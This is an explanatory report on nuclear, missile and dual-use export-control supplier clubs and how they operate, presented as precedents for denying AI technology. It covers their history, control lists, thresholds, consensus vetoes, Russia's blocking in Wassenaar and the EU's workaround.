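# Nuclear, missile and dual-use supplier clubs as precedents for denying AI technology

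## What a supplier club is and how the main ones came about

A supplier club is a group of exporting states that coordinate their national export controls without a treaty. The members agree on a list of goods and technology that could help a buyer make weapons, and on when to refuse to sell them. Four such clubs operate today. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear material and equipment, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. During the Cold War, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) did similar work for the United States and its allies.

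All of these groups practise or practised technology denial, which means refusing to export an item so that the buyer does not gain a capability. Their record is the closest precedent for current attempts to keep certain parties from getting advanced AI chips and models.

### The features of a club

The members of a supplier club make promises to one another that are only politically binding. Brockmann and Héau stress in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter of the 2024 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that members adopt guidelines and lists by consensus but carry them out through their own national laws. A government that breaks a guideline lets down its partners but does not, by that alone, break international law.

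A company that wants to export a listed item applies to its own government for permission. In all four clubs, national governments, not the clubs, make every licensing decision, according to *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual-use export controls*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation. Two members can therefore interpret the same guideline differently, and each can act on its own interpretation. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shares the work of applying the NSG's rules with the Departments of Energy and Commerce, according to its leaflet *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The European Union copies the clubs' lists into its shared export law.

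NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, notes that Wassenaar has no formal mechanism to enforce compliance because it is a voluntary association without a treaty. The same is true of the other three clubs. None has inspectors or set penalties, and they have very few permanent staff. Wassenaar keeps a small secretariat in Vienna, Australia runs an informal one for the Australia Group, and France and Japan act as points of contact for the MTCR and the NSG. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does have nuclear inspectors, but in this system they check what the buyer does with the goods, not whether the seller kept its commitments.

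In return, members mostly get information. They usually meet at least once a year, tell each other which licences they have refused, and compare notes on suspicious orders. Even the obligation to share information is weak. *Challenges to Multilateral Export Controls* (Brockmann 2019), based on interviews with current and former delegates, found that states often withhold intelligence they consider too sensitive for some other members and pass it to close partners instead.

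### Treaties, embargoes, cartels and alliances

Supplier clubs contrast with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, called safeguards. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons and to negotiate towards disarmament. The treaty also affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and it allows exports of specialised nuclear equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards.

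The NPT thus legally binds buyers as well as sellers, and almost any state can join. A club binds only sellers, and its existing members choose whom to admit. Its rules can still affect states that have not agreed to them. India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed outside the NPT, but they face the NSG's rules whenever they want to buy from an NSG member.

Supplier club rules name no country, unlike embargoes, which have a named target. SIPRI (2026) counted 14 United Nations and 22 European Union arms embargoes in force during 2025, against such targets as North Korea, Iran and the Taliban. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in June 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve common security aims, whereas sanctions single out one state or buyer to change its behaviour. They concede that governments have increasingly blurred the two. The neutrality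 of club rules has also always been partly a matter of wording. Since 1992 the NSG has required every buyer state without recognised nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all its nuclear material and facilities, not only the imported ones. In practice the rule affects the few states that refuse such inspection, because NPT members have already accepted it.

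Members of a supplier club follow common export rules but remain commercial rivals. Unlike a price cartel, which restricts supply so that its members can charge more, the club fixes no prices and divides no markets. One purpose of the rules is to stop a seller from winning an order by asking fewer questions than the others. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reports from British diplomatic files that French officials described their aims in roughly this way in 1975. The NSG's founders still worried about looking like a cartel. They had tried to keep their talks secret, but the press found out, and they published their guidelines partly to calm criticism.

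A supplier club is not an alliance, since its members have no duty to defend each other and may be enemies. The Soviet Union was among the first seven participants in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and both Russia and Ukraine belong to it today. The drawback of such broad membership is that Russia has used the consensus rule to block new list entries in the clubs it belongs to.

### CoCom and the first nuclear suppliers

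CoCom is the exception to much of this. The United States and its Western European allies agreed to form it in late 1949, and it began work in 1950, the year most accounts give for its founding. It had no treaty or charter. About 30 staff worked in an annex of the US embassy in Paris. By the end it had 17 members: every NATO state of the time except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia.

CoCom was a supplier club in form, but it differed from its successors in two ways. It had a declared adversary, the communist states, and each member could veto another's exports of listed goods, such as machine tools, to those states. No later club has given its members such a veto. When French officials joined the nuclear talks in the 1970s, they said they wanted to avoid a CoCom for nuclear technology.

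Nuclear exports began with few common rules. Canada supplied India with a research reactor, CIRUS, without safeguards, partly because the two governments made the deal before the IAEA existed. When India later sought a power reactor, the United States convened a Western Suppliers Group in the 1960s. The group helped its participants understand the problem but produced no coordinated controls, and France insisted on judging each export case by case.

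Article III.2 of the NPT requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. In the early 1970s, a committee of exporting states began working out what that phrase covered. It was named the Zangger Committee after its first chairman, the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The committee produced the first trigger list, a list of nuclear items whose export requires international safeguards in the buyer state. The list was short, and one diplomatic cable of the time described it as the lowest common denominator. France, which had not joined the NPT, refused to take part because the committee's authority came from the treaty.

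On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device built with Canadian and American technology. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, discussed a new suppliers' meeting with his planning staff that July, and the United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan. France was a major reason the group was informal. As the one major Western supplier that rejected the NPT, it could join a group that was not based on a treaty. Charles Van Doren, a senior American official, told the British that in retrospect it might have been wiser not to tie the Zangger rules to the NPT. France also said at the outset that it would not agree to institutions that formalised whatever the group decided.

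### The unfinished NSG of the 1970s

Stewart disputes the usual account that the NSG began as a working regime in the mid-1970s. He grants that the group agreed on a trigger list longer than the Zangger Committee's, and on guidelines that required assurances against explosive use and urged restraint in selling the most sensitive plants. Fifteen governments published these through the IAEA in February 1978. But the group had not settled three matters that participants had raised: full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, controls on dual-use goods (officials called them "grey areas"), and a permanent arrangement for meeting and sharing information. After September 1977, the full group did not meet again until March 1991.

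His main explanation is French opposition. In the summer of 1975, British officials thought that four of the seven suppliers favoured full-scope safeguards and that two more would go along if France did. France refused because it regarded rules based on the NPT as discriminatory, and because the policy of national independence inherited from Charles de Gaulle made concessions awkward at home. The suppliers decided by consensus, so France's refusal was enough to block the safeguards. French diplomats later argued against further meetings too, saying that developing countries would see the suppliers as ganging up on them.

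American priorities also changed when President Carter took office in January 1977 and focused on reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. His administration wanted France to cancel a contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, and France agreed. The administration then turned to a new international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of non-proliferation policy, told Stewart decades later that this had kicked the safeguards question "into the long grass". The study ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical fix for proliferation.

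Stewart argues that the gap in NSG meetings did harm, citing Pakistan's search for inverters. These are ordinary industrial power units, but a high-frequency type can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium, the other route to bomb material. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be buying them. With the NSG not meeting, British officials approached the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland one by one, then a second set of possible makers, and controls spread slowly and unevenly. Stewart thinks the NSG would probably have been a key forum for this work if it had kept meeting.

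That is plausible, though the files he cites give some reason to doubt it. Britain had its own motives for avoiding the group. It feared that the Soviet Union, a member, would exploit the matter to draw Pakistan closer, and it knew that France preferred informal contacts. Both obstacles would have remained had the NSG met every year. The evidence is also mostly British, so what it shows of French motives comes largely from what French diplomats told their British and American colleagues. The dormancy itself is not in dispute, as Brockmann and Héau also describe the group as largely inactive between 1978 and 1991. Stewart goes further and shows that governments chose to pause, knowing what they were leaving undone.

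The NSG's revival came after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. The Netherlands hosted the members in The Hague in March 1991, and a working group drafted a dual-use regime in only nine months. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group, cautioned that Iraq was not the only cause. He said governments had known about the dual-use problem for years, and the Gulf War created the support for a quick agreement. France had dropped its objection. It announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT and did so in August 1992, after which every NSG member was a party to the treaty.

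The Nuclear Suppliers Group met in Warsaw in spring 1992 and made full-scope safeguards a condition of significant new nuclear exports to states not recognised as nuclear-weapon states. It also adopted a separate dual-use list, and members agreed to meet annually and notify each other when they refused an export. National self-interest still played a part. During the drafting, Britain's Ministry of Defence worried that the new controls might make it harder to buy parts for British nuclear weapons.

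### Chemicals, missiles and the end of CoCom

While the NSG was inactive, governments founded two other clubs. In early 1984 United Nations investigators found that the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had been made with ingredients and equipment bought in several Western countries. The following year Australia brought 15 governments together to align their export controls. This became the Australia Group, which later added biological weapons to its scope and now includes 42 states and the European Union. Like the NSG, it was formed after exporting countries learned that their goods had been used in another country's weapons.

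The Group of Seven industrial powers set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to harmonise controls on missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. It now has 35 members, called partners, and also covers systems, including drones, for delivering chemical and biological weapons.

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed, and it closed on 31 March 1994. Its members agreed with other states on a replacement, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in December 1995, and it started work in 1996. A WTO table of participants lists Russia, Poland, Hungary and Romania as founding members, so several of the states whose access to technology CoCom had restricted now belonged to its replacement. The Arrangement's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods anywhere. Members report certain transfers and refusals to one another, but no member can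 block another's sale.

Wassenaar members gave up the power to block a sale, but they can still block changes to the lists. Each state may choose how strictly it applies a list, but as Brockmann explains, any addition, amendment or deletion needs the consent of every member, as in the other clubs. NTI's statement that Wassenaar also did away with the veto over list changes is therefore misleading.

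The table gives the membership of the four clubs, with totals that Brockmann and Héau recorded at the end of 2023. SIPRI's list of changes in security bodies during 2025 includes none for the clubs. China applied to the three clubs it is not in, but the applications stalled because members doubted its export record, and China's interest waned. India has joined every club except the NSG. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the NSG has turned down both India and Pakistan because they are not parties to the NPT.

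| | Nuclear Suppliers Group | Australia Group | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Nuclear items and related dual-use items | Chemical and biological weapons items | Missiles, drones and related items | Conventional arms and dual-use items |
| Founded | 1974 (first meetings 1975) | 1985 | 1987 | 1996 |
| Members | 48 | 43, including the EU | 35 | 42 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
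| Russia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes (2004) | No | No | No |
| India | No | Yes (2018) | Yes (2016) | Yes (2017) |
| Pakistan | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No | No |

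## How control lists, thresholds and denials work

Suppose an American company receives a foreign order for a turboexpander, a turbine that cools a gas by letting it expand. Ordinary gas plants use these machines, and so do plants that make heavy water. Heavy water allows a reactor to run on natural uranium and produce plutonium, so the NSG has put some turboexpanders on its dual-use list.

The company starts by comparing its machine with the list. A list entry is mostly a technical description with numbers in it, and those numbers are thresholds. For turboexpanders, one of them is the temperature at which the gas leaves the machine. If the company's model does not get cold enough, it falls outside the entry, and the company can usually ship it without asking anyone. (Controls on AI chips work the same way, with computing power in place of temperature.)

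If the machine meets the description, the company needs a licence. According to the NRC, the US Commerce Department handles applications for nuclear dual-use items, the NRC handles those for nuclear equipment and material, and the Energy Department handles those for nuclear know-how. The NRC and the Energy Department approve some exports in advance, depending on the item and the destination, and exporters must apply individually for the rest. The turboexpander application goes to Commerce, which consults other departments. Officials want to know who the buyer is, what it plans to do with the machine, and whether the machine might end up somewhere else. They can approve the sale, attach conditions such as a promise not to resell, or refuse it.

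If they refuse, the United States notifies the other NSG members, since the buyer may well try an Italian manufacturer next. Under the no-undercut rule, each member promises to consult the member that refused a sale before making the same sale itself. The MTCR has the same rule. In 2003 the Department of Commerce said that following it helps to prevent missile proliferation and stops one member's companies from profiting from another's restraint. Italy may still issue the licence if it disagrees with Washington after consulting it.

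The buyer might instead order a model just outside the threshold. Governments deal with this through catch-all controls, which require a licence for unlisted items when the end use or end user is suspect. Under the MTCR guidelines, exporters need a licence if the government has told them that a shipment may be intended for a system to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Exporters who already know of such a purpose must notify the government, which decides whether to require a licence. The Department of Commerce traces the American missile catch-all to an initiative that President George H. W. Bush announced in December 1990. The NSG's dual-use guidelines also include a catch-all paragraph.

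This kind of control would have suited the inverters that Pakistan was buying in the 1970s. But it works only if someone knows the customer is suspicious, and Brockmann found that members often keep such intelligence from one another.

### The NSG's two sets of guidelines

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) divides its rules into two parts. Part 1 covers the trigger list, and Part 2 covers dual-use items such as turboexpanders.

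Before a member approves a trigger list export to a state that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state, the buyer's government must protect the item against theft, accept limits on passing it on, and promise not to use it for a nuclear explosive. The state must also have full-scope safeguards, a condition the members waived for India in 2008.

That condition matters because older agreements with the IAEA covered only specified material, facilities or equipment, so a state could run an inspected imported reactor next to an uninspected plant of its own. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann report in *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (2025) that 182 states had a full-scope agreement at the end of 2024.

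Even full-scope inspections can miss secret programmes, because they depend largely on what the state declares. After the discovery of such programmes in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Of the 182 states, 142 had one in place. Several supplier governments also want to make the protocol a condition of trigger list sales. Brazil objects that this would be an unnecessary burden on states without nuclear weapons while the nuclear powers do too little to disarm.

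Part 1 covers enrichment and reprocessing plants separately because they can produce bomb material directly. Members promise restraint in selling them even to a buyer with full-scope safeguards. Under conditions added in 2011, the buyer should also be an NPT party that complies with its safeguards obligations, and should have an additional protocol or, until it does, belong to a regional inspection arrangement. The regional option accommodates Argentina and Brazil, which have a joint inspection agency. Suppliers should, as far as practicable, deliver enrichment equipment in a form that the buyer cannot copy. A supplier that doubts a buyer's intentions should refuse any trigger list sale, even if the buyer meets every formal condition.

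Under the Part 2 guidelines for dual-use items, a licensing officer decides whether the item is likely to end up in a nuclear explosive programme or an uninspected nuclear plant. The officer treats the buyer's safeguards as one piece of evidence, and full-scope safeguards are not a condition of supply. This makes the dual-use rules more flexible but also makes it easier for two governments to reach different answers about the same buyer.

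### The MTCR's two categories

Category I of the MTCR covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. It also covers their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance sets, and the related production facilities, software and technology. The usual explanation for these thresholds is that a simple early nuclear warhead would weigh roughly 500 kg and that 300 km was about the shortest distance that mattered in a regional war.

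Category I exports face a presumption of denial, meaning that governments refuse a licence unless the exporter shows exceptional grounds. The MTCR guidelines call this presumption "strong" and apply it whatever the purpose of the sale, so it also covers rockets for launching satellites. A partner may approve a Category I sale only on rare occasions. The buyer's government must first give binding undertakings about use and re-export, and the seller's government must take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use. Until further notice, partners do not authorise the export of production facilities at all.

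Category II contains less sensitive items, including complete rockets and drones that have a range of at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far, and a long list of components and materials, most of which have other uses. Partners decide these cases individually, considering factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes, how much the item would help in delivering weapons of mass destruction, and whether terrorists might obtain it. If a government concludes that the buyer intends to use any listed item, or any missile at all, to deliver such weapons, the strong presumption of denial applies whatever the category.

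Exporters also cannot avoid Category I controls by building a Category I item into a larger product. A system that contains such an item is itself Category I, unless the item cannot be removed or copied.

A rocket flies farther with a lighter payload, so the thresholds would still be easy to evade if governments relied on the manufacturer's figures. Under the MTCR's technical annex, governments therefore take account of a rocket's ability to trade range against payload.

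An invented example shows how this works. A single-stage rocket holds 3,000 kg of propellant and weighs 2,000 kg empty. Its manufacturer advertises a range of 286 km with a payload of 800 kg. The rocket's speed when the propellant runs out is

v = v_e × ln(m_0 / m_f)

where v_e is the speed of the exhaust (2,300 metres per second here), m_0 is the mass at launch and m_f is the mass after the propellant has burned. If we ignore air resistance and the pull of gravity during the burn, the greatest range is roughly

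R = v² / g

where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. With the 800 kg payload, the rocket weighs 5,800 kg at launch and 2,800 kg afterwards. It reaches 1,675 metres per second and flies 286 km, as advertised. With a 500 kg payload the masses are 5,500 kg and 2,500 kg, the speed rises to 1,813 metres per second, and the range becomes 335 km.

| Payload | Range | Category by these figures alone |
|---|---|---|
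| 800 kg | 286 km | Outside Category I: range too short |
| 700 kg | 301 km | Category I |
| 500 kg | 335 km | Category I |
| 400 kg | 355 km | Outside Category I: payload too small |

A manufacturer could advertise only the top or bottom row, making the rocket appear to fall short of Category I. It would still belong in Category I because it can carry 500 kg for more than 300 km. Gravity and air resistance would slow a real rocket and shorten its ranges, but reducing the payload would still extend them.

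### Wassenaar's lists and notices

Wassenaar has a munitions list and a dual-use list, which includes electronics, computers and sensors. The dual-use list has an annex of sensitive items and another of very sensitive items. Members promise "extreme vigilance" over the very sensitive ones, but each applies its own national conditions. Wassenaar has no equivalent of the MTCR's presumption of denial or the NSG's requirement for full-scope safeguards.

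The main obligation of Wassenaar Arrangement members to one another is to share information about sales to states outside the arrangement, and the *Basic Documents* (2015) set different reporting rules for different items. Members report refusals to export ordinary dual-use items in bulk twice a year, giving the destination, item, quantity and reason. They report each refusal of an item on either of the sensitive annexes separately, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, and name the buyer, any intermediaries and the stated end use. They also report approved exports of sensitive items in bulk twice a year, and deliveries of major arms every six months.

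Wassenaar has no binding no-undercut rule, so one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If a member approves a sale that is essentially identical to one that another member refused in the previous three years, it must notify all members, preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60. Because the notice comes after the approval, the government that refused has no guaranteed chance to object before the licence is issued. This duty applies only to items on the sensitive annexes, so members need not individually report undercuts on the rest of the dual-use list.

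Some members have read their obligations narrowly. The basic text commits members to control everything on the lists, but Russia and Ukraine stated in a footnote that they view the munitions list as a reference list to help select dual-use goods. France was also named in the footnote until 2009, when it asked to be removed.

### How members revise the lists

Members have to keep rewriting the entries as technology changes. Many governments outside the clubs copy the lists, partly because UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to have export controls. A change can therefore spread well beyond the membership.

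In the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), technical experts discuss proposed changes to the control lists, and the members adopt them by consensus. The group publishes the changes on its website after each annual plenary and sends them to the IAEA every three years for official publication. The latest cycle covered decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the IAEA published the revised lists on 21 April 2026. Each participating government can apply a change when the group announces it or wait until the IAEA publishes it. Two members may therefore use different versions of the same list for a few years, and an exporter in one country may need a licence that its competitor in another does not.

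Most revisions are small. In 2023, as Brockmann and Héau report, members added three newer processes for heavy water to the trigger list. On the dual-use list, they narrowed an entry on platinum-coated catalysts to cover only those used for heavy water or for recovering tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. They also changed the diameters in an entry on composite tubes to match those of controlled centrifuges. In 2025 they lowered the outlet temperatures in the entry on turboexpanders to reflect how the machines run, and added helium to the gases it covers. After such a change, the American company in the earlier example would have to check its machine against the list again.

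### Drones and the missile threshold

The MTCR's threshold for drones has been much harder to revise, because moving it would open a large arms market. It applies to drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The original concern was cruise missiles, which fly one way, but the American MQ-9 Reaper also meets the threshold, and it takes off from a runway, watches or strikes targets, and flies home. The MTCR does not cover manned aircraft, although a manned fighter can carry more over a longer distance.

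Christopher Ford, then a US assistant secretary of state, argued in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020) that the rule had become counterproductive because partners were refusing to sell slow drones that posed little nuclear threat, while sellers outside the regime, such as China, took the customers. In March 2018 the United States proposed to treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, other than cruise missiles, as Category II, reasoning that known cruise missiles fly faster. During the negotiations it lowered the proposed limit to 700 km/h and excluded drones designed for stealth. After more than two years of talks, including five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries, the partners still had no consensus.

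So the United States acted alone. On 24 July 2020 the State Department's spokesperson, Morgan Ortagus, announced in *Trump Administration Approves Updated Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Export Policy* (2020) that the government would "invoke its national discretion" and treat Category I drones slower than 800 km/h as Category II. In January 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021) applied the policy to drones licensed by the Commerce Department. It added a note to the missile regulations under which applications for these drones "will not be subject to a policy of denial". Officials instead decide case by case whether the drone would support weapons of mass destruction or hostile military activity, or might be diverted to such uses. The presumption of denial still applied to cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and fast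 combat drones, and the ban on exporting production facilities remained. The Bureau expected only about twenty more licence applications a year. The Biden administration kept the policy.

Ford defended the change by pointing out that a presumption, like the presumption of innocence, can be overcome by good enough evidence. He thought other partners had mistakenly treated the presumption in the guidelines as a ban. He was right that the guidelines allow exceptions and leave the decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. But they describe exceptions as rare, and the United States had declared the presumption overcome in advance for a whole class of aircraft. It had also spent two years asking its partners to amend the rule. The amendment was unnecessary if the existing text already allowed what the United States wanted, though Ford wrote that agreement would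 have been far better for the regime.

On 15 September 2025 the United States reinterpreted the rule again. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) quotes the State Department as saying it would review drone exports "similar to how it reviews requests to export manned fighter aircraft". According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), the department now decides each sale under the general US policy on arms transfers, which includes non-proliferation as a consideration. The 2020 policy kept the missile rule but exempted slow drones. The 2025 policy compares drones with aircraft instead of missiles, and the published wording contains no speed limit.

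Reuters (2025) reported that the change would open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. But the Reaper flies well below 800 km/h, and the 2020 policy had already lifted the presumption of denial for it. Something other than the threshold, perhaps political caution about Saudi Arabia, had probably also been holding up the sale.

The old threshold still applies to civil drones. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) let companies export certain long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to close US partners without an individual licence, but only if the drones cannot carry 500 kg for 300 km.

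The other partners had no formal way to stop any of this. It is uncertain how much harm the reinterpretations will do. The Congressional Research Service notes that RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk of buyers turning drones into cruise missiles. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, worried more about precedent, warning in 2018 that relaxing the rule for drones could legitimise relaxing it for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. After the 2025 change, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published much the kind of argument he had warned about. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls for more radical reform of the regime and treats the selective spread of more capable American missiles as "part of the solution".

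## How consensus lets one member block a club

The drone talks failed because the MTCR, like the other supplier clubs, decides by consensus. One member's objection defeats a proposal, however many others support it. A government that dislikes a proposal can also stay silent and let it through.

The consensus rule applies to the club's collective decisions. Any member can veto changes to the control lists, to the regimes themselves or to their membership, as the European Commission explained in its *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024). The veto does not apply to individual licences, as the chair of the Australia Group (2026) confirmed in June, and no member can stop another from controlling more than the list requires.

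Suppose 41 of Wassenaar's 42 members want to list quantum computers and one objects. The 41 can still require export licences under their own laws. But they have made no joint commitment to do so, they have no duty to report the sales they refuse, and governments outside the club that copy its list will not find quantum computers on it. Because removing an item also requires consensus, the lists tend to preserve whatever the members agreed before they stopped agreeing.

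### Russia in the Wassenaar Arrangement since 2022

Russia kept its seats in Wassenaar, the MTCR and the NSG after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and it gained a strong reason to keep Wassenaar's list short. EU sanctions ban the sale to Russia of everything on the EU's own dual-use list, with some exceptions (National Law Review, 2026), and the EU regularly copies new Wassenaar entries into that list. By agreeing to a new entry, Russia would therefore help extend the sanctions against itself.

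It is hard to establish exactly what Russia has blocked, because members do not publish failed proposals. In its white paper, the Commission wrote only that Russia "is reported" to have blocked controls on emerging technologies, relying partly on testimony to a US Senate committee. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* more firmly attributes the failure of several additions to a Russian veto.

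The best clue to what Russia blocked is what other governments later controlled without it. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) summarises a European Parliament briefing on the EU's 2025 update, which covered quantum computers, chipmaking and testing equipment, advanced chips, high-temperature coatings and 3D-printing machines. The update also covered peptide synthesisers, which make short chains of amino acids, but Russia had not blocked that control. It probably came from the Australia Group, of which Russia is not a member.

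The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) says that Russia has "consistently vetoed" additions since the invasion. If "consistently" means every time, the record of the annual plenaries contradicts this. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), the Italian chair reported new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing. Members also clarified an entry on materials for making semiconductors.

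In 2025, members revised entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater cameras and lights that they thought no longer had military significance. Members can therefore still agree on changes, but on a smaller agenda. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the low number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour.

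Russia can also block new members of Wassenaar, much as China's opposition has helped keep India out of the NSG. Montenegro began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago. According to *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a Radio Free Europe report republished by The Geopost, Montenegro's government says it meets all the formal conditions and that Russia has been obstructing the admission of new members for some time. The Russian embassy did not respond to reporters' questions. Relations between the two countries had soured well before 2022, mainly over Montenegro's accession to NATO, so the war in Ukraine does not fully explain the dispute. Albania has also been blocked, though the European Commission says only that "one of the participating countries" is responsible.

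Montenegro already applies the Wassenaar lists in its own law, but as a non-member it has no say in changing them and cannot see the members' reports. Its exclusion also leaves a task unfinished in its application to join the EU.

Other members cannot expel Russia, because that decision too would need Russia's consent. In January 2024, American and European officials considered either excluding Russia or carrying on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) cites a CSIS analysis that concluded Russia would neither vote for its own removal nor leave. Membership gives Russia status and a way to prevent the arrangement from being turned against it.

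The other members could in theory leave and found a new club, as CoCom's members did in the 1990s. But CoCom's members had all been on the same side in the Cold War, while Wassenaar includes India, South Africa and Türkiye, which have not joined the Western sanctions on Russia and would have little reason to follow. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no statement of its outcome seems to have appeared by 4 December.

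### The ways round the veto

Governments that wanted the blocked controls first adopted them on their own. The United States restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, Japan listed chipmaking equipment in May 2023, and Spain and the Netherlands adopted national lists within weeks of Japan. Measures like these are called plurilateral controls when like-minded states coordinate them outside a club's formal decisions.

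In September 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave other governments an incentive to match its export controls. It required licences to export quantum computers, some chipmaking tools and several other items to almost all destinations, but it also created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. Under the exception, an American company can ship a listed item without an individual licence to a country that has adopted an equivalent control on that item. The Bureau decides which countries qualify for each item, and no joint meeting of governments has to approve its decisions.

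The EU had a harder legal problem because the Commission can update the common EU list by itself, through a delegated act, only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted as members of the clubs or under treaties. When Russia vetoed a control in Vienna, the Commission therefore could not add it to the EU list this way.

Member states could still adopt national lists, and a 2021 regulation lets each apply controls from another's published list. The white paper found that this worked badly. A national control applies to goods leaving the EU, not to trade inside it. A Spanish company barred from selling a machine outside the EU could sell it to a customer in a member state without the same control, and that customer could legally export it. Most member states applied the published lists through catch-all controls, notifying exporters one at a time, so nobody could look up which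 rule applied where.

The white paper proposed two ways to add the blocked items to the common list. The Commission could ask the Parliament and the Council to legislate, or it could use a delegated act if the member states confirmed that they had accepted the relevant commitments internationally. Ministers backed the aim that spring, and Valdis Dombrovskis, then the EU's trade commissioner, welcomed their commitment to put controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia" into EU law, as Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) reported.

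The member states took the second route. On 23 May 2025 they told the Commission that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", further commitments to control additional items. The Commission treated these as the commitments the law required, although Wassenaar itself had not adopted them. This is a somewhat generous reading of the law, which refers to commitments that states have accepted as members of the clubs. Those words fit a common Wassenaar decision better than a promise by some members to go beyond one. Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, which may be why the statement includes the word "also".

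The Commission adopted the update in September 2025, and it took effect on 15 November after neither the Parliament nor the Council objected. Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* cites a Financial Times report that the Commission had acted without international consensus for the first time since the invasion.

The additions became known as the "500 series", after their numbers. The hundreds digit of an EU list number shows where the entry comes from. It is 0 for Wassenaar, 1 for the MTCR, 2 for the NSG, 3 for the Australia Group and 4 for the chemical weapons treaty. A 5 marks entries that no club has adopted, including quantum computers and chips above a set level of computing power.

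The same procedure was quicker the second time. The member states accepted another set of commitments on 15 April 2026, the European Commission adopted its update on 14 September, and Regulation 2026/2288 has been in force since 20 November. The Commission's power to make such updates originally ran for five years from September 2021, so the new regulation also depends on an extension, which the Commission requested in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

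The 2026 list combines the clubs' decisions with the EU's additions, and the two look quite different. The table lists some of the changes the National Law Review describes.

| Item | Old control | New control | Who agreed the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mode industrial lasers (general threshold) | Above 1 kW | Above 2 kW | Club members, by consensus |
| Rechargeable battery cells | Above 350 Wh/kg | Above 500 Wh/kg | Club members, by consensus |
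| Underwater vision and lighting systems | Listed | Removed | Club members, by consensus |
| Machines that build DNA or RNA | Chains over 1,500 bases | Chains over 500 bases | Australia Group, by consensus |
| Tools for coating and inspecting parts used in the most advanced chip printing | Not listed | Listed | EU member states |
| 3D printers with ultrasonic nozzles for explosives | Not listed | Listed | EU member states |
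| General technology for quantum computers | Listed | Partly released | EU member states |

The clubs that include Russia mostly relaxed controls in this round. The clearest tightening by consensus came from the Australia Group, which does not include Russia, and the EU states agreed most of the other tightening among themselves. This pattern would be expected if Russia were willing to loosen old controls and objected mainly to new ones, but one year's changes are a small sample, and the 2024 plenary did add controls.

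### Whether to keep the common list

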